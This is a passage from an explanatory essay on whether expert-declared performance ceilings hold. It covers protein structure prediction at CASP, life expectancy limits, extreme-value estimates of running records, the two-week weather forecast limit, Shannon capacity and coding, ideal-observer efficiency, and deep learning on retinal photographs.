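Better statistics produced most of the gains up to 2016. The jump in 2018 came from deep neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples. Programmers treated the grid of all pairs of positions in the chain as an image, with a mark wherever two positions touch, and trained networks on proteins of known structure to predict the marks. The networks could also estimate how far apart two positions were, which reveals much more about the shape than whether they touch. The first AlphaFold converted these estimates into forces that pulled a model of the chain into shape.

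Some of the information became available only after 1994. The statistical methods needed at least several hundred related sequences per protein, and sequence databases grew enormously over the period, so the ceiling for a predictor who relied on them rose while scores stayed flat. But more data does not explain the jump in 2018. Extra sequences from environmental samples made only a modest difference that year, while the new networks got better results from the same number of sequences.

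An observer in 2016 could have noticed that the accuracy of contact prediction had almost doubled in two years, although overall scores had not yet benefited much. Between 2018 and 2020, overall scores improved while the best contact score hardly moved, so an observer who followed only contact prediction would have missed the arrival of AlphaFold2.

Predictors still depend heavily on this stored information. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI coding agents could predict structures within a fixed time. They did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures and much worse without it.

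### Whether the new plateau is a ceiling

Scores for single proteins have levelled off again. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report a small improvement between 2020 and 2022 and almost none in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 by then. The share of structures whose best model was within 1 Å of experiment did not increase either. They conclude that for most proteins, models probably match experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see "barely any space for further improvements" in the path of the main chain.

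The flat scores alone cannot confirm these expert judgements about a ceiling. Nearly all the successful programs in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold, so they may share its weaknesses, much as professional Go players shared habits before AlphaGo. Better evidence comes from cases where the model and the experiment disagree and researchers can find out which was wrong.

Three of the 2020 targets had structures from NMR, a method in which researchers fit a structure to a large set of measurements. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compares AlphaFold2's models directly with those measurements. For two of the proteins, the models fitted at least as well as the experimental structures. One of these models had received a very low GDT_TS, and researchers used it to reanalyse the data and produce a better experimental structure. The third protein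 was flexible, and AlphaFold2's model fitted its data less well than the experimental structure did.

Crystals cause another kind of disagreement, because tightly packed molecules can push parts of one another out of their normal shape. Daniel Rigden, an assessor in 2020, examined 105 amino acids from seven proteins where good models differed from the crystal structure. He found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule. In those places, the models may be closer than the crystal structure to the protein's natural shape. The count is stronger evidence for this if correctly predicted amino acids were less often near a neighbouring molecule.

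The 2020 models also agreed less well with structures from lower-resolution X-ray data and from cryo-EM. Experimental error would produce this pattern, but most of the hardest targets also had the poorest data, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell whether AlphaFold2 did slightly worse on hard proteins or the experimental structures were less accurate. In 2024 an assessor compared models and experimental structures with the original cryo-EM maps and suggested possible corrections to three of the experimental structures.

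Large proteins are the main reason to doubt that programs have reached the ceiling everywhere. In 2024 the best model scored below 90 on 21 of 54 assessed structures, and 18 of those 21 came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids. Less precise experiments on large proteins, or movement between the proteins' parts, could explain some of these low scores. But when CASP (2026) announced its latest round, it listed large proteins among the "critical weaknesses" of current methods and said the 2024 results suggested "a performance plateau".

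Repeated experiments could help estimate the best score a predictor could reach. Suppose two laboratories measure the same protein, each with independent errors of typical size σ. Their structures will differ by about √2σ, or 1.4σ, while a perfect prediction would differ from each by only σ. Agreement between laboratories would therefore slightly understate the best possible score. But if both laboratories used the same kind of crystal, they could share a distortion, and their agreement would make the experiments look more accurate than they were.

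CASP tried such a comparison in 2024 on a different problem, predicting where water and ions gather around a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Two independent cryo-EM studies provided an estimate of the best possible agreement, and all 18 submissions fell considerably short of it. Part of the shortfall may come from how the assessors converted the predictions for comparison with the data. For complexes of several proteins, Kryshtafovych and colleagues say they have no data on the limit that experimental error imposes.

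### What the single-protein score leaves out

An experimental standard keeps predictors from judging their own work, but someone still has to choose which experiments to use. For most of CASP's history, the main score, GDT_TS, measured how closely a prediction matched the backbone of a single protein chain in a single shape. Most proteins work with other molecules, and many change shape in the process. A program could therefore reach the ceiling on GDT_TS for single proteins while much of what biologists want to predict remained difficult.

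Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly in 2022, after programmers adapted AlphaFold to predict them. In 2024 the typical best model scored about 0.8 out of 1 for identifying which amino acids touch across the boundary between proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* still calls the problem unsolved. More than 30% of the targets were very hard, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly.

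The structures of antibodies attached to their targets were especially difficult to predict. An antibody and the virus protein it binds have not evolved together over millions of years the way two parts of one protein have, so related sequences contain little of the evidence about points of contact that ended the earlier stall. The most successful group in 2024 combined AlphaFold with a traditional method that uses physics to fit molecules together, but it still scored poorly on three of eight cases. The 2008 belief that physics would be necessary may be partly right for this problem.

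Drug designers want to know how a small molecule sits in a protein and how tightly it binds. AlphaFold3's typical error in placing the molecule was just over 1 Å in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider 1 Å a realistic requirement for chemists, and about half of the results met it. Most of these targets were well-studied proteins with similar examples in the databases. Predictions of binding strength were poor and did not improve when participants received the experimental structures.

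For RNA, the 2024 results were much worse. Almost every model was inaccurate when no similar structure was known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Programs usually found the standard pairs that hold the double-helix sections together but missed the irregular ones. In one example, the best model contained none of the six irregular pairs found by experiment. The likely cause is a shortage of training data, since the public database added only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. 张 (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that a program called RNAbpFlow has since correctly predicted 12 of 14 RNA molecules in a benchmark where AlphaFold3 managed eight. RNAbpFlow needs no related sequences, but programs that use them still have some advantage on larger RNA molecules.

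Some molecules take several shapes, so a single predicted structure cannot be a complete answer. Assessors in 2024 counted partial successes on five of ten such targets, and found only one reasonably accurate model of a previously unknown shape. In a separate test on a flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein, participants could submit up to 1,000 shapes with an estimate of how common each one was. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data. Experiments may also have missed some shapes, so a model that looks wrong could show a real shape that nobody has observed yet.

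CASP designed its 2026 round around these weaknesses, with separate categories for antibody complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, multiple shapes, and difficult proteins. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models. The report gives rankings but no scores, so it does not show how much closer the antibody models came to experiment than in 2024.

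## Published limits that later data tested

The organisers of CASP put the ceiling at a score of about 90, and later results showed that this was several points too low. Demographers, statisticians and meteorologists have published similar limits on how long people can live, how fast they can run and how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. A limit with a number and a date is better evidence than a remark that a field is nearly complete, because anyone can check later whether the limit held. The limits that held can also be counted, whereas the old remarks people repeat are mostly ones that turned out wrong.

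Published limits come from a selected group of experts, because an expert who sees no limit nearby has no figure to publish. Comparing these limits with later data shows how well experts judged when they thought they could locate a ceiling, but it reveals little about the judgment of colleagues who doubted it.

### Limits to life expectancy

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which people would die if today's death rates at every age stayed the same. The highest national figure is comparable to the human frontier in a skill, because it reflects what people have achieved with existing medicine, food and sanitation.

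Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, plotted women's life expectancy since 1840 in whichever country had the highest at the time, and compared it with published limits. Life expectancy had passed every limit published from 1928 to 1990, on average five years after publication. The average excludes some newer limits that life expectancy had not yet passed.

Record life expectancy had risen in almost a straight line, from a little over 45 years for Swedish women in 1840 to almost 85 for Japanese women around 2000. It rose by 0.243 years, or about three months, per year. Oeppen and Vaupel argued that if life expectancy were close to a maximum, its rise would be slowing, and it was not. When an individual country appeared to level off, it had either finished catching up with the leader or begun to fall behind it.

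The earliest limit on the chart came from the American statistician Louis Dublin. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, he estimated the lowest death rate each age group could reach, using American figures as a guide, and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years for both men and women. He assumed no radical innovations, but his limit was too low even for the medicine of his day. Life expectancy among non-Maori women in New Zealand had already been 65.93 years in 1921, which Dublin did not know because he had no data for that country.

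Official forecasters were also cautious. In 1997 the Japanese government forecast that life expectancy for men and women combined would be 82.95 years in 2050. By 2024 it was already about 84, the average of 87.13 for women and 81.09 for men.

### The case for slower gains

Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (1990), in *In Search of Methuselah*, calculated that death rates would have to fall by 55% at all ages, or by 60% at ages 50 and over, for life expectancy at birth to reach 85. They estimated that curing the major degenerative diseases would reduce mortality by 75%, so reaching 85 would require a large part of that reduction. They considered it "highly unlikely" that life expectancy would exceed 85.

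Whether that limit has failed depends on whom it covers. Life expectancy at birth passed 85 years for Japanese women in 2002, but for Japanese men and women combined it was still about a year below that in 2024. Olshansky and colleagues also wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without a breakthrough in slowing ageing. Japanese women passed that figure in 1996 without such a breakthrough.

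The reasoning behind the limit is stronger than its numbers. Suppose 10% of babies die and would otherwise live to 70. Saving them adds seven years to life expectancy. If 10% of people die at 80 and would otherwise live to 87, saving them adds only 0.7 years. A country that has nearly eliminated deaths among the young must therefore reduce deaths among the old much faster to keep life expectancy rising at the same rate. For half a century, the leading countries did this. As Oeppen and Vaupel acknowledged, most gains before 1950 came from younger ages, while later gains came mainly from survival after 65. A Japanese woman's chance of living from 65 to 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 in 1950 to about 1 in 20 around 2000.

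*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply from the French demographic institute INED, disputes that life expectancy rises in a straight line. It finds that the pace of improvement has changed with its causes, and was slower when countries were reducing heart disease than earlier, when they were fighting infections. On this view, the next phase could be slower or faster, and the long-term average would be a poor guide to it.

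Olshansky and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 with *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, which examined the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall, and expected no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing itself. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, published by Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas in 2025, forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Depending on the method, the predicted gains from one birth year to the next were 37% to 52% smaller than for people born between 1900 and 1938. More than half of the slowdown came from death rates under age five, which had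 little further to fall.

The latest data support these findings about the pace. If record life expectancy had kept rising by 0.243 years per year, it would have been slightly above 90 in 2024, about three years more than Japanese women reached. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but Japanese women were already well below that trend in 2020, at 87.7. Oeppen and Vaupel had called a record of 100 in about six decades a reasonable scenario, but that now looks unlikely without a new source of gains.

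However, slower growth does not identify a ceiling, because a curve that is bending could level off at 90 or keep rising slowly past 100. The dispute is also about averages, not the oldest age anyone can reach. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* describes some researchers who infer a fixed maximum lifespan from the flattening averages, and others who object that death rates among people in their eighties and nineties have fallen significantly.

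### How statisticians estimate an ultimate record

One way to estimate a limit in athletics is to extend the history of world records into the future. Another is extreme-value statistics, which doesn't need that history. It is based on the best marks of many current athletes and how quickly those marks thin out towards the top. If many runners are close to the record and nobody is far ahead, there may be a limit just beyond them.

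The key quantity is the extreme-value index, γ. Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011), in *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*, explain that a negative index implies a finite limit, while a positive one implies none. When γ is negative, the best speeds roughly follow

speed = limit − c × rank^(−γ),

where c is a constant and the fastest performance has rank 1. In a made-up example, suppose that γ = −0.2 and the runners at three ranks have these speeds over 100 metres:

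| Rank | Rank^0.2 | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 35.8 |
| 243 | 3 | 36.3 |
| 32 | 2 | 36.8 |

The speed rises by 0.5 km/h each time the middle column falls by one. Extending the line to zero gives a limit of 37.8 km/h, or 9.52 seconds.

The estimated limit depends heavily on γ. If a statistician used −0.1 instead, and fitted the curve to the runners ranked 1,024 and 32, the predicted speed at rank 243 would change by less than 0.05 km/h, but the limit would become 39.2 km/h, or 9.18 seconds. Two curves that are almost indistinguishable in the data can therefore give limits a third of a second apart.

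Real estimates can be just as unstable. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues analysed indoor 1500-metre times, the best of which was 3:31.18. One method put the limit at about 3:11 (28.33 km/h), and another put it at 3:30.69. A statistical test rejected the model behind the faster figure, but the researchers also described the more flexible estimates of the limit as "quite erratic".

### Limits for the 100 metres

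Einmahl and Magnus (2006), in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*, applied the method to 28 events. They defined the ultimate record as the best performance possible at the time, given existing knowledge, equipment and drug rules. Their limits for the 100 metres were 9.29 seconds for men and 10.11 for women, when the records stood at 9.77 and 10.49.

Usain Bolt then lowered the men's record to 9.58 seconds in 2009, but the estimated limit rose. Einmahl and Smeets (2009), in *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, put it at 9.51, and Gruisen (2017), in *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory*, put it at 9.55. Gruisen suggested that the limit rose because most of the athletes who had entered the lists since 2005 had relatively slow times, which made the top marks look more isolated and the estimated curve end sooner.

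For the newest estimate, Einmahl and He (2025) used a much larger dataset than earlier work. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* covers 25,244 times by 5,618 men and 11,654 times by 2,528 women, with up to five annual bests per athlete instead of one time each. The extra times let them account for differences between runners, which reduced the statistical variance by about 35%. They estimated limits of 9.56 seconds for men and 10.34 for women, compared with records of 9.58 and 10.49.

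Einmahl and He think there is an even chance that someone could run faster than 9.56. Their more cautious limits, given with 95% confidence, are 9.49 for men and 10.20 for women. That leaves men about a tenth of a second at most to gain under current conditions. This is still the prevailing estimate in late 2026, and *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) cites it in a survey of limits in sport. No man has run faster than 9.58 since 2009, but too little time has passed since 2025 to test the estimate well.

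### Limits for the marathon

The same method did worse for the marathon. Tilburg University announced in a press release that men could improve the record by no more than 49 seconds, which implied a limit of 2:04:06. Haile Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 in Berlin in 2008. By 2014 the record was 2:02:57, more than a minute faster than that limit.

In 2017, Gruisen estimated the marathon limits at 1:59:55 for men and 2:15:17 for women. The women's limit was eight seconds faster than Paula Radcliffe's record of 2:15:25, which Gruisen ranked as one of the two hardest records to beat among the 26 events in the study. Brigid Kosgei beat that limit in 2019 with a time of 2:14:04. The men's limit lasted until 26 April 2026, when Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London, as Delayed Gratification's *A matter of time* (2026) reports. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirms the record.

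| Estimate | Event | Record when published | Limit | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus, 2006 | Men's 100 m | 9.77 | 9.29 | 9.58 (2009) |
| Einmahl and Magnus, 2006 | Men's marathon | 2:04:55 | 2:04:06 | 1:59:30 (2026) |
| Einmahl and Magnus, 2006 | Women's marathon | 2:15:25 | 2:06:35 | 2:09:56 (2024) |
| Gruisen, 2017 | Men's marathon | 2:02:57 | 1:59:55 | 1:59:30 (2026) |
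| Gruisen, 2017 | Women's marathon | 2:15:25 | 2:15:17 | 2:09:56 (2024) |

Many people doubted Ruth Chepngetich's 2:09:56, but Tigst Assefa had already run 2:11:53 in 2023, which was also faster than 2:12:57, the fast end of the range Gruisen gave for women with 95% confidence. Sawe's time was well within the range for men, which extended to 1:57:00.

Marathon runners adopted a new kind of shoe after 2017, so Gruisen's limit could have been correct for that year's equipment. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) found significant evidence that the shoes improved performances. But the shoes cannot explain why the 2006 limit for men was broken, because Gebrselassie broke it nine years before Nike released the Vaporfly.

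Gruisen's comparison includes 21 of Einmahl and Magnus' limits, and by 2017 athletes had passed only the one for the men's marathon. Anyone who knew only the marathon results would have thought the method much worse than it was. But many of the surviving limits were far from the record, such as 85 metres for the women's discus when the record was 76.80, so lasting a decade does little to show that they were accurate.

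Simon Angus, an economist at Monash University, took the other approach and fitted a curve to the history of marathon records. Monash University's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032* gives the limits that Angus calculated in 2019, 1:58:05 for men and 2:05:31 for women. According to The Conversation's *What can you do with 99 seconds?*, the men's figure was within seven seconds of an estimate from 1991 based entirely on physiology. Neither figure has fallen, but Angus revised the men's limit as runners got faster:

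| Year | Men's record | Angus' estimated limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2:01:39 | 1:58:05 | 3:34 |
| 2023 | 2:00:35 | 1:55:40 | 4:55 |
| 2026 | 1:59:30 | about 1:54 | about 5:30 |

The middle figure comes from Marathon Handbook's *Can We Calculate The Limits Of Human Performance?* and the last from Associated Press' *Lowering the marathon mark*. The record fell by about two minutes and the estimated limit by about four, so the gap between them grew. A few unexpectedly fast times can move the estimate this much, so its close agreement with physiology in 2019 was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

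Most forecasts of when someone would run a marathon in under two hours were too late. Significance's *When might we see a marathon world record* forecast that the best time of the year would fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and that the record might do so a few years earlier. Angus gave a 5% chance for 2024 and 2032 as the date by which the chance would reach 10%, according to 220 Triathlon's *How likely was Sabastian Sawe’s world record at the London Marathon* (2026), though news reports often say that Angus predicted 2032. An event with a 5% to 10% chance is surprising when it happens, but one such result cannot prove the odds wrong.

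### The forecast that women would outrun men

In 1992 the physiologists Brian Whipp and Susan Ward made the opposite mistake in a Nature article, *Will women soon outrun men?* They fitted straight lines to the speeds of past world records. The women's lines were steeper, and in the marathon the men's and women's lines would cross in 1998, at a time of about 2:02. At the end of 1998 the women's record was 2:20:47 and the men's was 2:06:05.

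Much of the rapid early improvement in women's marathon times came from more women training and racing. The Boston Marathon did not officially admit women until 1972, and the Olympics had no women's marathon until 1984. Once the sport had opened up, this source of improvement could not continue at the same rate, but Whipp and Ward extended the early trend in a straight line. The gap between the men's and women's records is still more than ten minutes.

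### The two-week limit for weather forecasts

Meteorologists have a different kind of limit, based on a theory of how errors grow. A forecast begins with measurements of the atmosphere, which always contain small errors. These errors grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that nearly identical states diverge. If every error doubled at the same rate, each halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by one doubling time, so better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

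In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that small errors grow faster. An error in the position of a small gust spreads quickly to a thunderstorm, then more slowly to a region and finally to the large weather systems that cross continents. In a standard version of the argument, each halving of the size of the disturbance multiplies the time it needs to spread to the next size by about 0.63. Suppose that the last and slowest step takes five days. The total time for an error that starts at an arbitrarily small size is then

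5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Measuring ever smaller disturbances adds less and less time, and the total never exceeds two weeks.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the familiar figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model left out some of the processes that drive large storms and dissipate energy, a weakness he later acknowledged. Newer simulations give somewhat longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

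Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They started each forecast from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, and compared the result with what had happened. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would reduce the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They did this for the first two days of the forecast, then extended the period three days at a time.

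They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, optimising each forecast over 14 days. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the procedure to 32 days. These forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns were useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, and they were detectably better than the ordinary forecasts for 33 days.

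The procedure required complete knowledge of the later weather, which no forecaster has. The experiment therefore shows that good starting conditions exist for GraphCast, but not that anyone could find them in time. The changes were about as large as typical measurement errors, so forecasters could not distinguish the improved starting conditions from the original ones with current instruments.

Because the procedure used hindsight, it might also have chosen starting conditions that cancelled GraphCast's own errors. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the improved conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather. Its average error four days into the forecast fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only half of the optimised information, which explains part of the difference. But much of GraphCast's improvement probably came from compensating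 for its errors rather than from a more accurate picture of the atmosphere.

GraphCast also does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. The version used in the experiment divides the globe into squares one degree wide, about 110 kilometres at the equator, which is too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather. They argue that if small disturbances had erased all the information after two weeks, no starting conditions should have produced accurate forecasts after 30 days. They think small disturbances may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

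This is a serious reason to doubt that two weeks is a firm limit, but it does not establish a new one. The optimiser was given the actual outcome and could adjust roughly ten million numbers, so it had many ways to steer a forecast towards that outcome. Vonich and Hakim point out that those numbers amounted to only 1.6% of the values the forecast had to match, and that an independent reconstruction of the weather gave similar results. A stronger test would find the improved starting conditions using only information available on the first day, then forecast weather that nobody had seen.

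The two limits also measure different things. Lorenz asked how long two almost identical atmospheres would stay similar, while Vonich and Hakim asked how long a change in the starting conditions could improve one forecast. The ceiling for a working forecaster depends on what instruments can measure today and may be well below both limits.

### Limits near the record and trends without limits

Experts who set limits too low often started from the best performance they knew of and allowed a little more. Dublin lacked the New Zealand data, and Gruisen's list of runners contained nobody faster than Radcliffe. Limits estimated with extreme-value statistics are more likely to be too low when one performance is far ahead of the rest, because there are few others nearby to suggest that the curve continues. The method estimates what is possible with current athletes and equipment, but readers easily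 take the estimate as a limit on what people will ever do.

Extending a trend avoids that mistake but can miss a coming slowdown. Oeppen and Vaupel based their scenario on 160 years of nearly constant progress, far more than Whipp and Ward had for women's running, and the pace still slowed soon afterwards. A straight line fitted to past records can't show when progress will slow. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to know what caused the progress and how much more that cause can contribute, which depends on facts such as how many children still die young or how many women have yet to take up the sport.

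Experts have both overestimated and underestimated how much the women's marathon record would improve. Whipp and Ward's trend line implied a time of about 2:02 by 1998, and Gruisen's 2017 limit was 2:15:17. The 2024 record was almost eight minutes slower than the trend line's 1998 time and more than five minutes faster than Gruisen's limit.

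## Proving a limit and finding signals that experts miss

Records, like those behind the marathon limits, show only what people have done. To prove that a ceiling is real, someone has to derive it from the task itself, not from people's performance. Showing that a supposed ceiling is only a limit of human perception is easier, because it takes just one performer who does better with the same information.

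### A proved limit on communication

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry. A channel is anything that transmits a signal, such as a telephone line or a radio link to a spacecraft. Suppose that the sender transmits one number at a time and the channel adds a random error that follows a bell curve. If S is the average power of the signal and N is the power of the noise, the capacity in bits per number sent is

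C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N).

If the signal has 15 times the power of the noise, 1 + S/N is 16, its base-2 logarithm is 4, and the capacity is half that, or 2 bits per number. A channel that carries 1,000 numbers per second can then reliably deliver at most 2,000 bits per second. To send a third bit per number, the sender would need more than four times the power, because 1 + S/N would have to rise from 16 to 64.

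Engineers approach this limit with codes, which add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors. The simplest code sends every bit three times and lets the receiver take a majority vote, which cuts the speed by two-thirds. Shannon proved that no code can make communication reliable above capacity. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) explains that below capacity, a long code chosen at random will very probably work, provided the receiver can decode it. But the obvious way to decode is to compare the received signal with every possible message, and even a message of 100 bits has about 10^30 possibilities, so engineers knew the exact limit but had no practical way to get near it.

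### The workshop where coding was "dead"

In April 1971 communications engineers met in St. Petersburg, Florida, for what became known as the "coding is dead" workshop. No written record seems to have survived, so the story comes mainly from a magazine column that the engineer Bob Lucky wrote about 20 years later. In Lucky's account, the coding theorist Ned Weldon argued that he and his colleagues were a small, inbred group cut off from reality for too long. Weldon's only slide showed rats that psychologists had confined to a pen.

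Weldon's complaint was therefore at least partly about how useful the research was. Costello and Forney suggest he meant that algebraic coding, the dominant approach, had reached the point of diminishing returns. Others at the workshop disagreed on the spot. Irwin Jacobs stood in the back row, held up an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding.

Anyone there could have used Shannon's theorem to calculate how much improvement was still possible. Sending uncoded bits with an error rate of one in 100,000 takes about 13 times the minimum power needed when bandwidth is unlimited. The best practical decoders of the time reduced the power by a factor of about four, so a further factor of about three was possible in principle.

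Later codes used up nearly all of that headroom. Engineers measure the distance from the limit in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is a factor of about two in power. The table compares each scheme with the Shannon limit for roughly the speed at which it operates, using Costello and Forney's figures:

| Scheme | Distance from the limit | Power used, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 dB | 6 times |
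| NASA's standard code before turbo codes | at least 2.3 dB | at least 70% more |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 17% more |
| Low-density parity-check code, simulated | 0.040 dB | 0.9% more |
| Low-density parity-check code, in theory | 0.0045 dB | 0.1% more |

Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design, developed turbo codes with his colleague Alain Glavieux. They work as follows:

1. The sender calculates a set of check bits from the message.
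2. The sender then scrambles the order of the message and calculates a second set.
3. The receiver uses two decoders, one for each set of check bits. Each decoder estimates the probability that each bit of the message is a 1.
4. The decoders exchange estimates and try again, many times over. Each passes on only what it has newly worked out, so that neither mistakes its own earlier guess for independent evidence.

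Robert Gallager had developed low-density parity-check codes, and a good way to decode them, by 1962, nine years before the workshop. They were far too complex for the electronics of the time, and researchers largely forgot them for more than 30 years. Costello and Forney estimate that technology became about a million times faster between 1971 and 2006.

Shannon's theorem was right, but the pessimists misjudged how close practical codes could come to the limit. Even the narrower claim about algebraic codes was premature. Reed–Solomon codes, which are algebraic, went into the Voyager spacecraft in 1977 and the compact disc in 1980, although other codes eventually reached the limit.

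*Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) reports that experts are again calling coding dead, now for the opposite reason, that codes have achieved capacity. They are nearly right about capacity, at least for simple links between one sender and one receiver. But the simulated code in the table handled blocks of ten million bits, which would cause a long delay in a telephone call. Engineers still have room to improve short codes, low-complexity decoders and networks with many users.

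### Comparing people with an ideal observer

Psychologists can calculate a similar ceiling for some visual tasks. They create the images, so they know the exact statistics of the target and the noise and can work out the best possible performance. They call the theoretical performer that achieves it the *ideal observer*.

Suppose a screen shows random noise, and on half of the trials a target makes one known spot 10 units brighter on average. The noise at that spot has a standard deviation of 5 units. d′ ("d-prime") is the difference between the average evidence with and without the target, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The ideal observer uses only the brightness of that spot, so its d′ is 10/5 = 2. Its best rule is to answer "yes" whenever the spot is more than 5 units brighter than the noise average, which is right 84% of the time.

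Experimenters cannot see the evidence inside a person's head, so they work backwards from the score. In this task, someone who is right 69% of the time, with no bias towards "yes" or "no", has a d′ of 1. Efficiency is then

(d′ human / d′ ideal)² = (1/2)² = 25%.

The ratio is squared because d′ grows with the square root of the amount of independent evidence. A person with 25% efficiency does as well as an ideal observer given a quarter of the evidence. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, which tests people on images with the kind of noise found in medical scans, treats efficiency as the fraction of relevant information that a person uses.

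For a larger target, the ideal observer has to combine many pixels. As *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes, the observer gives each pixel a weight, adds up the weighted values and compares the total with a threshold. The weights depend on the target's shape and on how the noise is correlated between pixels.

People can be fairly efficient at perceptual decisions. *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* puts the highest efficiencies at about 50%, citing Horace Barlow and others. One of Barlow's tasks was to detect a change in the density of a pattern of random dots. Even an ideal observer makes mistakes at this task, because random patterns sometimes look denser by chance.

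Reading words in visual noise is much less efficient. Denis Pelli and colleagues reported in 2003 that efficiency falls in inverse proportion to word length, so someone who is 10% efficient with single letters would be about 2% efficient with five-letter words. People apparently need to identify each letter separately, while an ideal observer can combine faint evidence from the whole word. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* finds that people are better at combining the sight and sound of a word than at combining its written parts.

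Efficiency also depends on how faint the target is. The ideal observer's d′ grows with the square root of the signal's energy, while d′ in human hearing grows roughly in proportion to the energy. Suppose a listener matches the ideal observer at a d′ of 3. To reach a d′ of 1, the ideal observer needs one-ninth of that energy and the listener needs one-third, so the listener's efficiency falls to 33%. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* uses this argument to show that human efficiency at detecting faint signals cannot exceed about 33% for hearing or 24% for vision at a d′ of 1. An efficiency figure can therefore mislead unless it is reported with the difficulty of the task.

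A low figure also doesn't show whether people fail to take in the information or take it in and use it badly. If the evidence makes one answer 80% likely, someone who always chooses that answer will be right 80% of the time. Someone who chooses it only 80% of the time will be right in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, even with perfect perception. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* calculates how much this habit would lower efficiency.

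The eye's limits are another possible cause. *Grouping in object recognition* describes a way to allow for them. Experimenters measure how much energy a letter needs for a person to identify it on a clean screen, and subtract this from the energy it needs on a noisy one. The remainder shows how well the person copes with the noise.

These calculations are possible because the experimenters know how they made the images. Nobody can specify the exact statistics of photographs of living tissue, so nobody can calculate an ideal observer for them. The best available evidence that experts miss signals in such photographs is another performer that does better with the same ones.

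### A patient's sex in retinal photographs

Ophthalmologists have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-nineteenth century. They knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from it, and had little reason to look for one because the patient's records already included it.

Researchers at Google found that retinal photographs contain information about a patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, published in a journal in 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. For sex, the network had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 in both groups, where guessing would give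 0.5. If someone picked a man and a woman at random, there was a 97% chance that the network would give the man's photograph the higher score for being male.

The networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years in the British group, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. They did much worse on body mass index, where their average error was 3.29, compared with 3.62 for always guessing the average. But this does not show that the photographs contain little information about body mass, because a better network might find more.

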